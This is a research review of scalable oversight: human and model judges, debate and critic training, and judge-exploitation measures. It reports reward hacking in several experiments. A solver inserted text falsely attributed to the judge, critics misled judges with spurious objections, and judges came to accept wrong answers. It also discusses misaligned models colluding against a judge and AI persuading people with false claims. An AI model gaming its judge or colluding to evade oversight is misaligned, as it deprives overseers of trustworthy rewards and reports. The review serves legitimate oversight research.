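In Shi and colleagues' experiment, help from a model made people less accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. One group saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Another worked through smaller questions that Gemini had mostly answered already. On the questions that the assisting model got wrong, people were right about 36% of the time without help, and 21% and 22% of the time in the two groups with help. Their accuracy on the questions it got right rose by 7 and 12 points, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

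When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people rarely chose the right one. On the questions about deception, they did so only 11% of the time. The researchers had hidden Sonnet's ranking and shuffled the answers, so people were not just picking the one at the top. They may have found the wrong answer convincing for the same reasons Sonnet did.

These comparisons are less secure than Jain and colleagues', because Shi and colleagues have no record of assigning people to conditions at random. Neither of the 2026 experiments tested evidence without a verdict, the most successful form of help in the original experiment, so it is unclear whether that would work with newer models.

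### How the human share shrinks

One of Shi and colleagues' datasets gives an idea of what happens as models improve. It has 240 test questions about facts people can look up on the web, and the same human answers can be compared with both models. People without help were right 80.4% of the time.

| | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| People right, model wrong | 10.0% | 4.1% |
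| Best gain from routing | 5.0 points | 0.4 points |

With the more accurate model, people had fewer than half as many errors to correct, and the largest gain from routing fell from 12 questions to one. These figures are only a rough guide, because the two models differ in more than accuracy and the researchers picked the best routing rule after seeing the results.

Better confidence scores would let people correct more of the remaining errors. Suppose that a model either knows the answer to a two-option question or guesses, and that its confidence always shows which. If its accuracy is a, it guesses on a share 2(1 − a) of the questions and gets half of those right. Sending all of them to people whose accuracy is h gives:

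gain from routing = 2(1 − a) × (h − 0.5)

If h is 71.3%, as it was on Jain and colleagues' doubtful sentences, the gain is 5.2 points for a model that is right 87.7% of the time. This is over three times what people without help actually added, so better confidence scores could have made a large difference. The gain falls to 2.1 points for a model that is right 95% of the time, and to 0.4 points at 99%. Better confidence scores can therefore increase the human contribution for a while, but that contribution still shrinks in proportion to the model's errors.

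Published experiments may make the human judge's contribution look larger than it is in everyday use, because researchers look for tasks on which models still fail. Xu and colleagues left one dataset out of their routing tests because GPT-5-mini was already right 98.3% of the time. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty candidate datasets, and the most common reason for rejecting one was that the model already scored too high.

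A falling human share can also be the right division of labour. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model and a person each had a figure in a maze, and the team won as soon as either figure reached the target. The model decided which figure would move on each turn. GPT 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, always began by moving its own figure when its route was shorter or the routes were equally long. When the person's route was shorter, it turned to the person 82.5% of the time. Command R, a much weaker model, often involved the person but was not selective in this way.

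All four participants had co-written the paper, and the mazes were small. The model also had a map that showed who was closer to the target. With questions of fact or safety, it would have to identify when a person is more likely to be right, and the confidence scores in the 2026 experiments were often a poor guide to that.

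## The human role when a model judges during training

When developers use a judge's verdicts as rewards, each mistake by the judge changes the model. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of the answers in a test set but tends to accept wrong answers that sound authoritative. If few answers in the set sound that way, the weakness hardly affects the score. But training rewards the model for every wrong answer the judge accepts, so the model produces more of them. Because of this effect, which researchers call reward hacking, accuracy on a fixed set of questions is a poor guide to how well a judge will do in training.

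Researchers have mostly used model judges to study the problem, because training needs more verdicts than people can easily give. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) describes a small experiment in which one training run used at least 9,600 verdicts. A person spending five minutes on each would need 800 hours.

### How a judge's accuracy changes during training

Wang trained two very small models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with other models as judges. The judges, which were not trained themselves, saw each solution but not the right answer. The reward was their estimate of the probability that the solution was right. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, the share of the smaller model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were right fell from 33% to 25%.

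Training lowered s, the term in the break-even condition for the judge's accuracy on the model's wrong answers. This judge rejected almost three quarters of them at the start but only 14% late in training. A stronger judge, Qwen2.5-7B, went from 84% to 53%. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally harder to exploit, so measuring starting accuracy has some value. But even the best judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers.

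The errors were often ordinary. One solution that Qwen2.5-7B accepted had the correct number of pictures drawn by each of three people (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A person who redid the sum would have caught this.

### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure for judges whose verdicts serve as rewards. It compares what a model earns by arguing for the right answer with what it earns by arguing for a wrong one. Let p₁ be the probability the judge gives to the right answer after the model has argued for it, and p₂ the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer after the model has argued for that. Then:

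agent score difference = ln(p₁) − ln(p₂)

If the result is positive, honest answers earn more. The two probabilities come from separate sessions, so they don't have to add up to 1. They do add up to 1 in a debate between identical debaters who speak at the same time, because the judge sees the same transcript whichever debater we count as "the model".

This comparison covers three ways of judging a hypothetical model that is right 90% of the time when it chooses its own answer. The judge can always believe the model, hear only the model but be somewhat sceptical, or judge a debate.

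| Protocol | p₁ | p₂ | Agent score difference | Average probability given to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always believing the model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 90% |
| Sceptical judge, one model | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 76% |
| Debate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 70% |

The last column assumes the model chooses its own answer in the first two protocols. For the second protocol, for example, the value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 76%.

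The two measures rank the protocols in opposite orders. A judge who defers always believes the model, which gives the most accurate verdicts here but rewards the model as much for lying as for telling the truth. Gain over deferral is therefore the right measure for getting correct answers today, but a poor one for choosing a training reward. Julian Michael made the same point when he objected that a judge who defers to a model is not supervising it.

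Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school maths questions with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. Some of the models it judged could use a calculator, but the judge could not. Of the methods tested, debate favoured honest answers most. Consultancy did worse than rewarding the model for agreeing with what the judge already believed, apparently because talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate.

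The measure only works if an experimenter knows the right answers and tells the model when to lie, so the result depends on how well the model lies on request. It also describes a judge only at one moment, before training has exposed the judge's weaknesses.

### Training models to debate

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to win debates about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on people's verdicts from two earlier debate experiments, so people influenced the rewards without judging any of the new debates.

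As the debaters got better at winning, the judge became four percentage points more accurate. When Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants to persuade the same judge without an opponent, its accuracy did not improve. Training almost doubled the amount of text that debaters quoted from the stories, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' methods also worked much more reliably than the consultants' on a different judge, GPT-4o, which suggests the consultants had partly learned the quirks of the original judge.

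The debaters' replies to each other seem to have mattered little. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two consultants' arguments for opposite answers, written without seeing each other's. Both models are now several generations old, and the experiment measured the judge's accuracy rather than the trained model's.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured the trained model itself. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace people's. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. One copy of the trained model, the solver, wrote a solution, and another, the critic, argued that it was wrong. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer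 was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

For comparison, they trained a solver with the same judge but no critic, and another with an automatic checker that had the right answers. The table gives each solver's highest accuracy on problems it had not trained on.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
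| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic checker | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the judge alone and the checker, a performance gap recovered of 45%. The floor in this calculation is the accuracy of a model trained with the judge alone, not the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%.

The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method whose accuracy doesn't fall if they train for too long.

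Without a critic, the solver learned to insert text falsely attributed to the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not learn these tricks, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

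Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its assessments to 50 words. One critique no longer kept the judge reliable, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the loss. A reply had made no difference with the normal judge. So debate seems to help most when the judge can't solve the problem unaided, which is the situation people would be in when judging a much more capable model.

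### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early tests without a word limit, the critic's messages grew longer and longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. The solver almost always lost, whether it was right or wrong, so it learned almost nothing from its rewards and its accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for going over. They think a critic trained this way will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

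The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the solver has to prepare for any objection. Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and objected to harmless ambiguities in the problems' wording. Under one version of its instructions, it was supposed to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because only attacks earned rewards.

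A word limit can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge. A critic that can identify the right solution could have the same difficulty convincing a human judge.

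In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which shares its title with the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. A critic that lies is therefore acceptable if the solver ends up correct and honest. Kenton and colleagues discuss another training experiment in which the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, yet the solver's accuracy rose. The accuracy of the verdicts can therefore fall while the trained model improves, which is another reason not to rely on verdict accuracy alone.

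### When a critic helps a weak judge

Training is expensive, so it would be useful to know in advance whether a critic will help. The pairings where a critic helped in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, such as Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as the judge, suggest testing whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. The paper tested only five pairings, so this rule is plausible but not established. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further replies by either side added nothing measurable.

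There is some dispute about whether this was debate. The critic was free to agree with the solution, and the paper describes it as closer to a verifier than an advocate. One objection is that this set-up is only a more elaborate way of grading answers, but scalable oversight has to work when a model is trying to win. The researchers accept that their format is not adversarial. Their results therefore show that a second opinion can improve a weak judge's labels, but not that the labels would stay accurate once training gave the critic a reason to mislead.

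As a cheaper substitute for training, the research group Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to each problem and favoured those a weaker judge scored highest. On programming problems, this made the chosen solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. Choosing the most damaging critiques as well made no measurable difference, which suggests that an ordinary critic was good enough.

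Kenton and colleagues, however, found in preliminary tests that critics that did not learn alongside the solver helped no more than having no critic. The two results may conflict because picking the best of 20 solutions puts much less pressure on a judge than a full training run, which gives the solver time to learn how to get past a critic that never changes. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 selected questions in its main tests, too few to rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

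### Which tasks remain for people

Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current models to judge the training of the next generation. They think people would then design the rules of the debate, audit the results and improve the protocol instead of evaluating outputs directly. One practical reason for this change is that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens.

The case for a smaller human role is strongest for facts that can be checked, and it is based partly on measurements. In several experiments outside training, models were already at least as accurate as people. In training, a weak model judge with a critic produced a solver more accurate than the judge. Kenton and colleagues had no human judges, however, so they did not measure whether people would have done better or worse. An automatic checker, where one exists, does better than both kinds of judge, as the 77.3% in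 their experiment shows.

People may still be needed to supply values. Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate partly to help AI systems learn complex human goals and preferences. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that some formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as the definition of a correct answer, and design the protocol so that a computer needs to ask for only a few of them. A model could predict those judgements, but if its prediction differed from the human judgement, the human judgement would still determine the correct answer.

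This case rests on argument, because the experiments hardly test it. They use maths, code, puzzles and reading questions, since researchers need an answer key to detect reward hacking. Agreement with the key shows that a judge can recognise right answers, but it is weak evidence that the judge would weigh privacy against convenience as the people affected would. Low human accuracy on such questions is equally weak evidence that people's values aren't needed.

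An experimenter could test the human role directly by asking people for verdicts on questions of value, giving them time and information to reconsider, and measuring how well a model judge predicts their considered views. The experimenter would also have to measure how much people disagree with each other, because a model can't match everyone.

Another task for humans is checking the automated judges. Some practical evidence suggests they can do this, since researchers found the critic's tricks by examining debates and then changed the rules. But those researchers had an answer key that showed accuracy was falling, and an auditor of open-ended research or writing would not have one.

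Unlike judges, auditors don't need to be right about every answer. Suppose 5% of transcripts contain the same trick, and an auditor notices it half the time. After reading 60 random transcripts, the auditor has a 78% chance of having noticed it at least once. If the auditor notices it only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 26%. Someone far too inaccurate to provide rewards could therefore still find a common problem, but probably not a rare or very well hidden one.

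Bodkin and colleagues also propose auditing people. Independent auditors would pick a piece of AI research and development and ask those responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work that depended on it would stop until they could. Bodkin and colleagues expect this to make staff check more carefully, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable relied less on automation. In their data from open-source AI projects, the number of human review comments per line fell as the amount of code grew. This supports their diagnosis, but whether the audits would work remains unsettled.

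People might also rule on questions that have no agreed answer. If the question is what a community should value, their views are part of the answer. But some questions have a true answer that nobody can yet verify, such as whether a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that for these questions "human approval does not indicate correctness". If developers train AI systems to produce research that reviewers approve, the remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

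Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute mention that 19th-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light, without good evidence. Later experiments corrected them, but developers may not get a second chance if they wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it weakens the case for treating a person's final approval as a safeguard on such questions.

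The remaining reason to keep people is to avoid trusting one model to judge another. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that debate gives accurate verdicts only if both sides are trying to win. Already misaligned models could instead agree to fool the judge, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton want debate training to begin with models that are not yet misaligned enough to do this.

Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of the problem by telling the solver to give wrong answers. Training soon taught it to ignore the instruction, because right answers received more reward. This result is encouraging, but a model prompted to give wrong answers differs from one that has learned to deceive, and the judge was not working against the researchers. No experiment described here has tested a judge that secretly sides with the model it is judging.

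Some indirect evidence supports using people as an independent check. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, a model's errors overlapped less with people's than with a second model's. Kenton and colleagues also point out that their judge and solver had similar designs and training data. A person could therefore be useful despite being less accurate than a model judge, but only if the model being judged can't persuade the person as easily.

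### How easily models persuade people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK discussed political policies with either an AI model or a human persuader. In one experiment, the human persuaders were 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about something unrelated. The AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

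The number of factual claims a persuader made explained most of the differences in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims explained less. People could barely tell when claims were false, as the correlation between the share of false claims and people's sense that their partner had made things up was only 0.05.

When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to messages about as long and as slow as a human debater's, its persuasive advantage disappeared. This resembles the effect of the word limit on Kenton and colleagues' critic, and suggests that people, like model judges, can be swayed by sheer quantity. A limit might therefore protect human judges too, though not completely, since the restricted model was still as persuasive as elite debaters with extra coaching.

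The models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. The fading would be little help in training, where the reward depends on what the judge believes at the end of the conversation.

The participants had one-sided conversations about opinions. They weren't asked to act as judges and didn't read an opponent's reply, so the experiment doesn't show that people would do badly in debates. It is more worrying for the idea that people should supply the values, because their views are supposed to count on questions like these. If a model can change those views during the session, its reward partly measures its own influence.

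Agent score difference can be roughly estimated for earlier experiments with human judges by replacing the judge's probabilities with the share of verdicts each persuader won. In Michael and colleagues' sessions between people, honest consultants won about 88% of the time and dishonest ones 40%, for a difference of ln(0.88/0.40) = 0.79. In debates, the honest side won 84% of the time and the dishonest side 16%, for a difference of 1.66. By this measure, too, honesty was a much greater advantage in debate than in consultancy.

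In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people chose the right answer 82.4% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it, and the wrong answer 44.9% of the time when the model argued for that one instead. The log of the ratio between these rates is ln(0.824/0.449) = 0.61. For people who took the quiz alone, the same calculation gives ln(0.702/0.298) = 0.86. Rewarding the model for agreeing with people's unaided answers would therefore have favoured honesty more than rewarding it for persuading them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found the same pattern with a model judge.

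These figures come from judges that no model had trained against. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which training on human feedback made models more convincing even when they were wrong, so human judges can be exploited too. Unlike a frozen judge, people can learn from being fooled, but developers lose that advantage when they train a judge on a fixed set of human verdicts, as Arnesen and colleagues did.

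### Protocols that allow for human error

One response is to give people small checks instead of asking for an overall verdict. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person reviewing a model's claim accepts it only after enough checks have passed, and rejects it as soon as one fails. For example, someone reviewing a conference schedule could pick requirements at random and see whether the schedule meets them. Eloquence doesn't help a claim get accepted, because the decision depends only on the checks.

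The paper proves limits on how often such a review goes wrong, even if the person makes mistakes. Suppose each check has at most a 50% chance of passing a false claim, and the person makes a mistake in at most 2% of checks. A false claim then passes a single check at most 52% of the time, and passes seven in a row at most about 1% of the time (0.52⁷). If the model always answers properly, a true claim passes all seven at least 87% of the time (0.98⁷).

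If the person makes mistakes on 10% of the checks, the limit on how often false claims are accepted rises to about 3%, and the protocol guarantees accepting a true claim only 48% of the time. Adding more checks would catch more false claims but reject more true ones. The person's reliability on small tasks therefore matters a great deal, and may be lower than designers expect. The paper cites experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgements of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

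The guarantees also depend on finding suitable checks. A schedule or a calculation can be broken into parts that a person can test, but it's much less clear how to break down a research conclusion or a judgement about fairness. The paper's experiments used models in both roles, so the error rates of human checkers are still an assumption.
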